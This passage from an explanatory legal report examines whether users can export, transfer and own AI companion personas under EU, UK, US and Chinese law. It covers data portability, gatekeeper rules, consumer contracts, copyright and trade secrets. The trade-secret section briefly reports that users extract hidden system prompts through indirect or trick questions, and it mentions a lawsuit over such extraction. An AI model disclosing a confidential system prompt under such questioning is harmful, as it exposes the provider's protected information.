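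The right may also cover whole conversations. In 2023 the CJEU held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and that a company may have to supply extracts or entire documents if the data makes no sense without them. Ana could argue that her side of a chat makes no sense without Milo's. That argument wouldn't cover every reply, since a story Milo told about a storm at sea may contain nothing about her.

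The right of access is less useful for moving Milo. If Ana makes her request electronically, the company must answer in a commonly used electronic form, but the file doesn't have to be structured for reuse by other software, and she can't demand that the company send it to a competitor. She can still upload the copy herself, and the lack of a standard format matters less when a language model will read the file.

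It makes sense for Ana to use both rights in one letter, asking for everything under Article 15 and for the portable part in a machine-readable format under Article 20. The Working Party treats data that a user has transferred to a new company as "provided by" that user, who can then move it again. By the same logic, a note that ChatGPT inferred about Ana would count as provided by her once she uploaded it to another service.

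### What the new provider has to do

Under Article 20, the new provider may refuse Ana's data, as the Working Party explicitly states, and no one has to make the data work in the new service. A provider that accepts the data must keep only what is relevant to its service, and it takes on the GDPR's duties for whatever it keeps. It could take Milo's entire transcript, extract three facts about Ana's job and delete the rest without breaching Article 20.

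Article 20 grants two of the four forms of the claim, both with limits. A user can download part of the persona, and can have it transferred directly if both companies are equipped for it and the new one is willing. The article does not oblige the new company to accept the persona, and it does not grant access to the model.

### Rulings and proposals since 2025

Recent changes in EU law have mostly affected access requests. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The court ruled on 19 March that a company may refuse a request made solely to create a claim for compensation. According to *CJEU*, a note on the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, even a first request can be abusive, but the company bears a heavy burden of proving the person's intent.

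This ruling is unlikely to hurt Ana, because she wants the data itself. In 2023 the same court also held that a patient could get a free first copy of dental records without giving a reason, even though the patient was considering a claim against the dentist.

A proposed change to the GDPR could make her purpose matter more. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under wording quoted in an analysis on Mondaq, a company could refuse access to someone who "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would have to show this, but only to a "reasonable level". A provider might argue that rebuilding a companion elsewhere has nothing to do with data protection. Ana could answer that control over one's data is part of data protection, as Article 20 shows, and that an unusual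 purpose isn't an abuse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities have asked for a rule that depends on abusive intention.

Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how such a rule might have affected earlier cases. Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's software matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose much of this. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Uber could have resisted more easily under the proposed wording, because the drivers wanted evidence for a dispute. A provider might raise the same objection to companion users who ask what it changed, or which model wrote which reply.

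None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had also proposed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can start only after that.

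Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) describes the EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on collecting training data for generative AI from the internet. The guidelines deal with what goes into a model, so they don't settle whether a user can take a chatbot's replies or memories out of a service.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's portability right when it left the EU. The text in Fieldfisher's *Article 20 Right to data portability* has the same conditions, and the national regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also counts observed data and excludes profiles that the company created. The ICO's *Right to data portability* is more helpful than the EU guidelines on inferred data. If someone making a portability request clearly wants this data too, the company must include it, because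 the person could get it through an access request anyway. The ICO is stricter about shared data. Where several people provided it, as with a joint bank account, the company must be satisfied that all of them agree, which would affect Ana's group chat.

The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The Act lets ministers create "smart data" schemes, which can require companies in a chosen sector to share customers' data with third parties when those customers ask. Ministers would have to make regulations for AI services before companion users could benefit.

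In the United States, the general privacy laws with portability rights are state laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents request the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about them. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or psychological tendencies. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, including those they generated internally. A Californian in Ana's position therefore has a good claim to see all of Milo's notes about her.

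The duty to use a portable format is narrower. It applies only to information "obtained from the consumer", and only as far as is technically feasible. The word "obtained" raises much the same problem as "provided" in Article 20. The user's own messages clearly qualify, the inferred notes probably don't, and Milo's replies are open to argument. California also amended its definition of personal information in 2024 to recognise that such information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. That could help someone whose data is in an adapter, but it doesn't entitle them to the adapter or the model.

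Among other states, Virginia, Utah and Texas limit the portable copy to data that the consumer previously provided to the company, so a user there would face the same dispute over memories as Ana does in Lisbon. Colorado and Connecticut give residents a portable copy of their personal data without that limit, which is a better basis for claiming the notes and any replies that discuss the user. Since July 2026, Connecticut's right of access has expressly included inferences.

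None of these state laws requires the new service to accept the file, and many small businesses are exempt. California's law applies to companies that have revenue above about $26.6 million a year or trade in personal information on a large scale. A companion app with a few thousand users could fall below both thresholds. Its Californian users might have no right under that law even to a transcript, though its users in the EU could demand one.

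## What competition, consumer and chatbot laws add

Under data protection law, a provider can argue that Milo's replies aren't Ana's data, and a new provider can refuse whatever she brings. Other laws only partly fill these gaps because legislators wrote them to address other problems, such as dominant platforms, faulty digital products, costly cloud contracts and chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers.

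### Continuous access under the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(9) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires gatekeeper platforms to give users continuous access to data they provided or generated through their activity, along with free tools for moving it. Companies the user authorises can collect the data in real time, whereas under the GDPR Ana might wait a month for a single file.

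The European Commission illustrates the article with Google Search. A user can let another company collect her search history through Google's Data Portability API for up to 180 days before she has to authorise it again. If the same rule applied to ChatGPT, Ana could keep Milo there and have each new message copied to a second service. If she told Milo on ChatGPT that she had lost her job, the Milo on the second service would have that message too. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, argues that such feeds would let people judge AI services on quality and not on how much data each one already has about them. Data would flow only from ChatGPT to the second service, unless the second company was also a gatekeeper or chose to send data back.

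The article would also settle some of the disputes over Milo's files. The Act's definition of data includes non-personal data, so Milo's invented years at sea would count. His replies have a better chance of being covered than under the GDPR, because Ana could argue that her activity generated them when her messages prompted them. A gatekeeper could answer that data generated by a user's activity means records of what the user did. The Commission's usual examples are posts, likes, searches and purchases, and a record of someone's searches needn't include the results.

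A gatekeeper might also refuse a transfer on privacy grounds. In draft guidelines from October 2025, the European Commission and EDPB (2025) discuss a similar conflict over rival app stores. They tell gatekeepers to choose the GDPR-compliant measures that least obstruct the Digital Markets Act's aims. By that reasoning, a gatekeeper worried about Ana's secrets should warn her or check the recipient before it considers refusing.

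### ChatGPT and the gatekeeper test

To become a gatekeeper, a company must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position or be likely to gain one soon. Under the Act, a company that passes a set of numerical thresholds is presumed to meet all three conditions.

| Threshold | Does ChatGPT pass? |
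|---|---|
| EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average value of €75 billion in the last year | Yes: investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 |
| The same listed service in at least three EU countries | Yes, if ChatGPT is a listed service |
| 45 million monthly end users in the EU | Yes: its search function alone has 159.1 million |
| 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Probably, depending on who counts |
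| Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years | Not yet for search, which OpenAI launched in October 2024 |

Bendinelli thinks ChatGPT probably passes both user thresholds and cites a figure of one million business users. But the Act counts only businesses that use the service in the course of supplying their own customers. A shop that sells through ChatGPT clearly qualifies, but a firm whose staff use it to edit internal memos probably doesn't.

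A company that passes every threshold must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties begin six months later. The company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also investigate and designate a company that misses a threshold. In doing so, it takes into account how hard it is for users to switch, and a three-year attachment to Milo would be an unusual but good example of such lock-in.

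The harder problem is that the Commission designates a company for particular services, chosen from ten categories that include search engines, social networks, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not chatbots. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". ChatGPT may fit when it searches someone's calendar or orders groceries. When Milo jokes with Ana about hospital soup, he doesn't give her access to another service or control a device. An app that only converses would probably fall outside the definition, however many users it had.

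Designation as a search engine would be little better for Ana. Article 6(9) covers data from "the use of the relevant core platform service", so OpenAI could argue that it had to export her web searches but not her three years of conversation.

The Act may already cover some companions because of the apps they run in. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the Act applies to AI that is an integral part of a designated service. WhatsApp and Instagram are designated, so someone whose companion is Meta AI inside one of those apps may have a right that Ana lacks. The Commission would first have to agree that the chatbot is integral to the app.

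### What the Commission has decided so far

ChatGPT is not a gatekeeper service. On 30 July 2026, Bonini reported in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights* that the Commission might designate it under the Digital Markets Act. The same day, Stan described the plan in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* as a step under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about illegal content and risks to the public.

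The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August that ChatGPT was a "Very Large Online Search Engine". By January 2027 OpenAI must start to assess and reduce risks from the service, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. These duties could change how ChatGPT treats people who are attached to it, but they don't give those people a way to move a companion to another provider.

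Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which is only part of what people do with ChatGPT. They compare this to Snapchat's designation, which the Commission based on its social network and not its messages. They think gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", but describe the test for it as heavier.

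The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 services from seven companies in May 2026. None belonged to OpenAI and none was a virtual assistant. On 8 December 2026, the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* announced two additions, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. A small companion app may well run on one of these, but its users couldn't use Article 6(9) to get their companions from the cloud company, because the cloud company's customer is the app's maker.

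The European Commission could have proposed a category for chatbots in its first review of the Act. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded instead that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that some of those who responded on AI thought the existing rules were enough if the Commission enforced them, others wanted generative AI added as a category, and a smaller group thought any regulation of AI services was premature.

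The Commission has promised to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which it can decide without new legislation. Its listed concerns about AI are mostly those of competing companies, such as access to operating systems, cloud computing and data for building rival products. It gives less prominence to users who want to take their conversations with them when they leave a chatbot. The next review is due in 2029.

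National governments have little room to act sooner. The Act bars them from placing further duties on gatekeepers to make digital markets fairer or more open to competition. Portugal could still pass a general consumer law, as long as it was compatible with EU law and didn't depend on a company's gatekeeper status.

### Getting a story back when the contract ends

EU consumer law applies to companion apps of any size. Directive (EU) 2019/770, which member states have applied since January 2022, governs contracts for digital content and services. It covers subscriptions, and also free services if the company uses people's personal data for purposes, such as advertising, beyond running the service and meeting its legal duties.

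Under Article 16(4), a consumer who terminates the contract can ask for any content "other than personal data" that she provided or created while using the service. The company must hand it over free of charge, within a reasonable time, in a commonly used and machine-readable format. Personal data stays under the GDPR, so the two laws together cover the text Ana wrote herself. She can claim a line in Milo's description under the GDPR if it is about her, and under the directive if it is only about a fictional cook.

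The company can refuse in three situations.

| Exception | Milo's description | A story Ana wrote with Milo |
|---|---|---|
| The content has no use outside the service | Doesn't apply: other chat programs can load it | Doesn't apply: anyone can read it |
| It relates only to the consumer's activity on the service | Doesn't apply: it describes a character | Doesn't apply to the story, but would to a log of when she wrote it |
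| The company has merged it with other data and can't separate it without disproportionate effort | Unlikely: it sits in her account settings | Unlikely: it sits in her chat history |

The description clearly qualifies. The story is a harder case because it must have been "provided or created by the consumer". Suppose Ana and Milo wrote a 30,000-word detective novel in alternating passages, and the model generated 18,000 of the words. Ana could argue that she created the whole novel, using the model as a photographer uses editing software, because she chose the plot, rejected passages and asked for new ones. The company could argue that she created only her 12,000 words. Her argument is stronger the more she directed and edited, and weak if she mostly told the model to continue.

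The directive has a separate rule for content that several people made together, but it only lets the company keep using that content while other consumers can still use it. It doesn't stop a co-creator from retrieving the content. As under the GDPR, a user attached to a character that a stranger published has little claim to its definition.

Ana's right to retrieve her content also depends on termination of the contract. The directive lets consumers end a contract when the company fails to supply the service, when a serious fault remains uncorrected, or when a change leaves them substantially worse off. According to its recitals, the retrieval right is meant to stop people from putting up with a bad service for fear of losing their content. It is less clear whether the right covers someone who cancels out of boredom, and national law may matter there. The directive also sets no general notice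 period for closing a service, and a right to retrieve content is of little use once the company is insolvent and its servers are off.

### When the provider changes the service

Article 19 of the directive, which covers changes to a service, comes closer to what happened to users of GPT-4o. It applies when a company changes a service supplied over time in ways that go beyond what is needed to keep it up to the required standard. The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. The company must also inform the consumer clearly and can't charge extra.

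If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then terminate without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. She gets back what she paid for the remaining period, and the retrieval right applies. A subscriber who lost a companion to a model update could therefore leave with a partial refund and the non-personal text she had created.

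Much depends on what counts as harm. Under the recitals, this is judged objectively, by the features that are normal for services of that type. OpenAI could point out that GPT-5 was the more capable model and that a general assistant comes with no promise of a particular personality. Ana would answer that her custom instructions were a feature of the product and no longer produced the same character. Her argument better suits an app like Replika, where people paid for the relationship. If a court accepted that losing GPT-4o was more than a minor harm, the same-day withdrawal of August 2025 would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give advance notice. The fifteen days' notice users got in 2026 might be enough.

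The termination right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. This is the closest EU consumer law comes to giving users continued access to a model. But the company decides whether to offer it, and most companies will find it cheaper to lose a few subscribers than to run an old model for them.

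Member states generally can't strengthen these rules, because the directive forbids national laws that diverge from it on the matters it covers. The EU itself would probably have to extend the list of what companies must hand over.

### Robots and cloud contracts under the Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since September 2025 and contains two sets of rules that sound promising. One gives people access to data from connected products, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* defines as items that collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate it. That definition covers a companion robot but not a phone app.

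Suppose Milo lived in a small robot on Ana's kitchen table. She could ask for the data it recorded about being touched, moved or switched on, and have the manufacturer send it to another company, though the Act doesn't allow gatekeepers to receive it. The recitals exclude conclusions that a company draws from the data through substantial further investment, and content such as recorded audio. The manufacturer therefore probably wouldn't have to share what the robot had learned about how to talk to Ana.

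The Act also covers virtual assistants, but only where they interact with a connected product. If Ana told Milo to turn off a smart lamp, the Act would cover the data from that command but not their conversation about Iva. It generally exempts manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, unless they are part of a larger group. Many makers of companion robots may fall under this exemption.

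The other set of rules helps customers switch between data processing services, which mostly means cloud computing. The provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. The data they must export includes input and output "cogenerated" by the customer's use, except material protected as intellectual property or trade secrets. "Cogenerated" would describe Milo's replies better than any wording in the GDPR does.

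ChatGPT probably doesn't count as a data processing service when Ana uses it to talk to Milo. The definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable computing resources. A company that rents servers gets that access, and some software sold over the internet also qualifies, but Ana only gets replies. She could point out that the Act counts private individuals as customers, but the contract terms it prescribes make more sense for a business moving its databases.

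The rules may still indirectly help someone who uses a small companion app. The app's maker can move to a cheaper host without paying an exit fee, which might keep the service open. But the maker can't take a rented model with it, because the weights belong to the model's developer.

### Companion laws in the United States

Several US states now regulate companion chatbots directly, mainly to prevent deception and self-harm. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant like ChatGPT can fit this definition even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion, so the wording would be a reasonable starting point for a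 portability law.

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know are minors, operators must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require operators to export anything, to give notice before changing or deleting a companion, or to do anything for users when a service closes.

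New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly gives users no right to a copy of a companion's memory. It requires a protocol for detecting signs of self-harm and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Yet whether the law covers a system depends partly on whether the system remembers earlier conversations and uses them to personalise later ones.

Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, is the closest American precedent for moving a relationship between services. It requires social media companies to open an interface through which users can share their posts and connections with other services, continuously and in real time. Every covered company needs such an interface, so the Act comes nearer than EU law to placing duties on both ends of a transfer. As passed, however, it applies only to services whose content comes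 mainly from their users and on which those users interact. A service that offers only private conversations with a model doesn't fit that definition. A site where people publish characters for one another might, but the Act would cover what users posted there more readily than what they said to a character in private.

Another Utah law, HB 452, could make transfers harder. It forbids suppliers of mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing users' health information or messages, with exceptions such as when a health-care provider requests the information and the user agrees. No exception obviously covers a user who wants her history sent to a rival chatbot, though she could probably still download it and upload it herself. The ban makes sense as a protection against data brokers, but its drafters may not have thought about people who want to switch providers.

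Limits on data retention conflict more directly with a right to export. New Jersey bill A5607 would generally limit the retention of chat logs to two years. If Ana lived there and had written to Milo at a steady pace, the provider would have deleted about 13,300 of their 40,000 messages by the end of the third year. She could then export only the last two years of messages, and anything older would survive only if she had saved it or the service had turned it into stored memory. The bill would reduce the damage from a data breach, a serious concern with intimate conversations. A legislature could provide both protections by requiring the provider to offer a download before each deletion.

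### China's rules on human-like AI

Of the rules covered here that were written for companions, only China's address closure. Those rules led Doubao and Qwen to end their companion features in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft required providers to respond properly when they took a feature offline or when a technical failure made the service unavailable, with measures such as advance notice and a public statement.

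The draft didn't require an export or say how much notice users should get. Leaving these choices to each company may help explain why Doubao and Qwen treated their users so differently. The draft did require an easy way to leave an emotional companion and an option to delete chat data. Providers could share conversations with third parties only if the law allowed it or the user expressly consented, so they would be allowed, but not required, to transfer conversations at the user's request.

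China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, could compel a transfer. Article 45 lets people copy their personal information and have it moved to another company if they meet the regulator's conditions. Regulations in force since January 2025 set much the same limits on such transfers as Article 20 of the GDPR. Neither law requires the receiving company to recreate the companion.

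### The laws compared

The table shows how far the main laws cover each of the four forms of the claim. "Partly" means the law covers only some of the material or only some of the companies.

| Law | Download | Direct transfer | Acceptance by the new provider | Access to the original model | Position of a companion on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Partly: data the user provided | Where technically feasible | No | No | Covered |
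| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Yes, from gatekeepers | Yes, continuously | No | No | Not covered unless the Commission designates ChatGPT, and perhaps not then |
| Directive 2019/770 | Partly: non-personal content, after termination | No | No | No, but offering the old version removes the right to terminate | Covered if the user pays, or if OpenAI uses her data for other purposes |
| Data Act, connected products | Partly: data from the device | Yes, but not to gatekeepers | No | No | Not covered |
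| Data Act, switching | Yes, for cloud customers | Provider must help with the move | No | No | Doubtful |
| US state privacy laws | Partly: varies by state | Generally no | No | No | Covered in states that have such a law |
| Utah Digital Choice Act, as passed | Yes, from social media | Yes, continuously | Partly: companies must open an interface | No | Not covered |
| California SB 243 and New York's companion law | No | No | No | No | Probably covered, but with no right to move it |
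| China's privacy law, Article 45 | Yes | Under set conditions | No | No | Depends on whether the law reaches the provider |
| China's human-like AI rules, 2025 draft | No | Only permitted | No | No, but notice of withdrawal | Depends on whether the service is offered in China |

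## Who owns a persona

Ana can use most of these laws without owning anything. Owning a work means being able to stop others from copying or using it, and a right to a copy of one's data doesn't give that power. Similarly, the recipient of a letter has long been able to keep it, but the writer holds the copyright and decides whether anyone may publish it.

Someone who owns part of a persona may still be able to stop a new provider from running it. Ana wrote Milo's description, but the provider wrote the hidden prompt and trained the model. Other personas imitate a studio's character or a real person, or come from a card that a stranger shared. Users disagree about who owns their exchanges with a companion. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), one participant claimed sole ownership, while a few felt they shared it with the AI, though the law does not recognise an AI as a co-owner.

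### Copyright in the words and the character

Ana's page of instructions is the simplest part. Copyright protects original text that shows a little creativity, and hers easily qualifies. The copyright covers only her wording, so anyone else may invent a dry-witted ship's cook.

Copyright law treats Milo's replies differently. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that copyright covers AI output only where a human has determined enough of the expression. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) cites the report's finding that prompts alone give users too little control to make them authors of the output. When the Office tested a prompt for a picture of a cat, the system chose the cat's breed and pose and added a stray human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The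 Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes the user an author. By that reasoning, Ana's 20,000 messages influenced Milo's 20,000 replies but did not make her their author.

She has a better claim to output that visibly contains her own writing, or that she has edited or arranged creatively. In the detective novel they wrote together, she would own her 12,000 words and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but nobody would own the model's 18,000 words as generated.

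Courts have not changed this position since the report. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had named a machine as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The artist Jason Allen's case raises that question more directly. He says he used at least 624 prompts to make a picture that the Copyright Office refused to register.

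If nobody owns Milo's replies, the provider can't easily use copyright to withhold them, and a new provider generally needs no licence to load them. The exception is a reply that repeats someone else's protected text, such as a song lyric. The lack of an owner helps Ana move Milo, but it also means she can't use copyright to stop a stranger with the transcript from copying him.

US law can protect a character separately from the text it appears in. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Milo's portrait helps with the first requirement, but a dry old ship's cook is close to a stock figure. Changes in his persona over time could also weaken the case for protection. In 2020 the same court refused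 to protect the Moodsters, cartoon characters who each represented an emotion, partly because their names and looks had changed from one version to the next.

Even if Milo passed the test, Ana could claim only what she had created, so not his habit of changing the subject to food when she criticises herself, which came from the model. The traits that developed over three years of chats, which may be the ones she values most, are the least likely to have an owner.

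EU law leads to similar results. It protects an author's own intellectual creation, which requires free and creative choices. In 2023 a Prague court found that an image generated from a prompt was not a protected work. National courts have protected some characters. For example, Germany's highest civil court has held that copyright can cover Pippi Longstocking.

### What the terms of service say

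Contracts often give users more ownership than copyright law does. Under Character.AI's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content License*, the user owns the replies "as between you and Character.AI". This would make it hard for the company to claim ownership of the replies when a user asked for them, though it can't create a copyright that the law denies. In return, the company takes a permanent licence to use the character and the replies for any purpose. Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the terms, notes that popular public characters can stay online after their creator deletes the account.

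Other companion apps use similar wording. Chai Research's *End User License Agreement* (2026) lets users keep ownership of what they contribute, but gives the company a perpetual licence to use or sell it and allows the company to delete it without notice. Zhan, Xu and colleagues found in *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) that Replika also takes a perpetual licence and that Nomi may use its users' content in a sale of the service.

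*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) compared the policies of six companion apps, including Character.AI and Nomi, and recorded no mention of data export in any of them. Users may still have a legal right to a copy of their data, but they wouldn't learn about it from these policies.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that users' ownership may count for little in practice. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, signed in November. The contract required a court order transferring users' chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed.

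Wright (2026), in *Character.ai Wants to Sell Millions of User Chats to the Highest Bidder*, reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, partly because the chats included confidential details of users' mental health. The company answered in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which offered over $32 million, would keep the platform running. Users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

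This may be a good outcome for an adult who wants to keep talking to the same character, and much better than a closure. But the company could move millions of personas to a buyer of its choice, while a user who preferred another provider would have to rely on whatever export the law or the company allowed. Excluding minors' data protects minors, but it could also remove characters that teenagers published and adults became attached to.

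### Characters written by strangers

Most people who publish characters are individuals rather than studios. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected 5.76 million character descriptions from Character.AI, written by 337,863 creators, or about 17 each. Suppose Ana had become attached to one of these characters instead of writing her own. The creator would own any original text in the definition. The creator's licence to Character.AI would let Ana chat with the character there, but would not by itself let her copy a private definition to a competitor.

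A card that the creator posted as a downloadable file is different, because people share such files for others to load. Sharing one seems to imply permission to load it for private use, but not to sell access to the character. If the definition is hidden, Ana could have a model write a new description from her transcript. That would avoid copying the creator's text, but an especially distinctive character might still be protected. Platforms could simply ask creators, when they publish, whether users may take the character elsewhere.

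### Hidden prompts as trade secrets

A provider has a stronger claim to its system prompt than to Milo's replies. Its employees presumably wrote the prompt, so copyright may protect the text. Trade secret law may protect it too. In the United States and the EU, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A carefully tuned companion prompt could meet that definition until someone published it. Not all companies keep their prompts secret, and Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps.

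Users sometimes get a model to reveal its prompt by asking indirectly. Trade secret law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but a contract may forbid it. Chai's terms, for instance, prohibit reverse engineering the app. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, accusing it of using trick questions to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, so rival businesses, at least, risk being sued.

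Ana can describe Milo's habits from her own transcript without the prompt. That is hard to call theft of a secret, because she is recording what he said to her. A portability law could let the provider keep the prompt and still forbid terms that stop users from rebuilding a persona from their own conversations.

### When a studio objects

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025 over chatbots based on its characters. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) quotes Disney's complaint that users would "falsely believe" it had licensed the chatbots. Character.AI then removed the characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*. A Character.AI spokesperson said in Axios's *Scoop* (2025) that the company wanted to give rights holders tools to build their own experiences on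 its platform. Disney later bid $20 million in the bankruptcy and won assets that included a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

People attached to a removed character can also lose their chat history with it. Character.AI told users they would lose access to this history when it took down an earlier group of characters in October 2024.

Suppose a right to portability had allowed a user to move a companion based on a Disney princess to a second service. The old provider's copy would do Disney little further harm, since it would only record past conversations. But the new service would be generating new dialogue in the character's voice, and Disney could send it the same letter. *Infringement Through Imitation* (Herrera, 2026) concludes that such chatbots most likely infringe copyright and that platforms should be liable because they generate and control the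 characters. If courts agree, the second service would have good reason to refuse the import or delete the persona later.

Studios are already suing over what AI systems produce. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes cases against the image company Midjourney and MiniMax, which also makes the companion app Xingye. Those cases concern pictures and video, where copying is easier to show than in a private text chat. Disney also has less reason to complain of consumer confusion when only one person can see the companion, though this wouldn't settle the copyright claim.

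A duty on new providers to accept personas would therefore need an exception for infringing characters, but the duty to export could be broader. A user whose character disappears should still get her own messages and, in most cases, the character's replies, because those replies are also a record of her life.

### Real people, living and dead

Copyright doesn't protect a face or a voice, but other laws do. California restricts commercial use of a living person's name, voice or likeness without consent, and Tennessee expanded its law in 2024 to cover simulated voices. According to IPWatchdog, the US Copyright Office has recommended a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas. A provider may withdraw a persona's voice even when the resemblance is disputed. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky in May 2024 after the actor Scarlett Johansson said it sounded like her, although the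 company said the voice was someone else's.

Chai's terms require written permission from every identifiable person in a user's contributions. Chen, who modelled her companion on a former boyfriend, would have needed his permission. If he persuaded one provider to delete the simulation, portability would let Chen take it to another, and he would have to find it and object again. A studio can pay lawyers to do this, but most private individuals can't. An export could carry a note that the person depicted had objected, and a new provider could be required to check for this note before running the persona.

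Legal protection of a person's identity after death varies widely. California's right lasts 70 years but covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, which excludes most parents. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found that Character.AI's users disagree about chatbots of dead people, and recommended that platforms adopt policies on memorials.

### Four personas compared

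Several of these claims apply at once to a provider's stock character. Suppose Ana had started with Ani, an animated companion offered with xAI's Grok, and spent three years giving it memories and private jokes. xAI could object if a competitor copied Ani's artwork or advertised under the name, but it would have a weak claim to the jokes.

| Persona | Who could object to a move | What the user could reasonably take | What the new provider could do |
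|---|---|---|---|
| Original persona, such as Milo | The old provider, over its hidden prompt | Description, chat history and memories | Run the persona |
| Studio's character | The studio | Chat history and memories, as a record | Refuse it, or get a licence |
| Provider's stock character, customised by the user | The old provider, over artwork, name, voice and prompt | The user's additions, chat history and memories | Run a companion with the same history but a new name and face |
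| Simulation of a dead parent | Other relatives and heirs | Chat history and any material the user supplied | Run it privately, if the family doesn't object |

A simulation of a dead parent is the hardest case because the people with competing claims may all be grieving. Suppose Ana had built a simulation of her late father from his letters and a photograph. His heirs own the copyright in the letters until 70 years after his death, and Ana may share it with her sister Iva. Portugal's civil code also requires consent to reproduce a person's portrait, which after a death comes from the family, starting with the surviving spouse. Ana's mother could therefore object to the use of his face, and Iva to the use of his letters. Neither objection would entitle them to read what Ana had said to the simulation, or justify stopping her from keeping a copy.

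## How obsolete software, games and robots are preserved

Even if nobody objects to Ana keeping a copy of Milo, the copy may not do anything. A saved transcript, for example, can't answer her. Librarians, game players and robot owners have faced similar problems for decades, and they have four main ways of dealing with software that its maker has abandoned.

### Four practices

Archiving means keeping a program's files safe, even if the program never runs again. An archivist copies the files from a decaying disk, notes where they came from, and checks from time to time that the copy hasn't changed.

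An emulator is software that imitates old hardware closely enough for the original programs to run unchanged on a new machine, so a laptop can play a console game from 1985.

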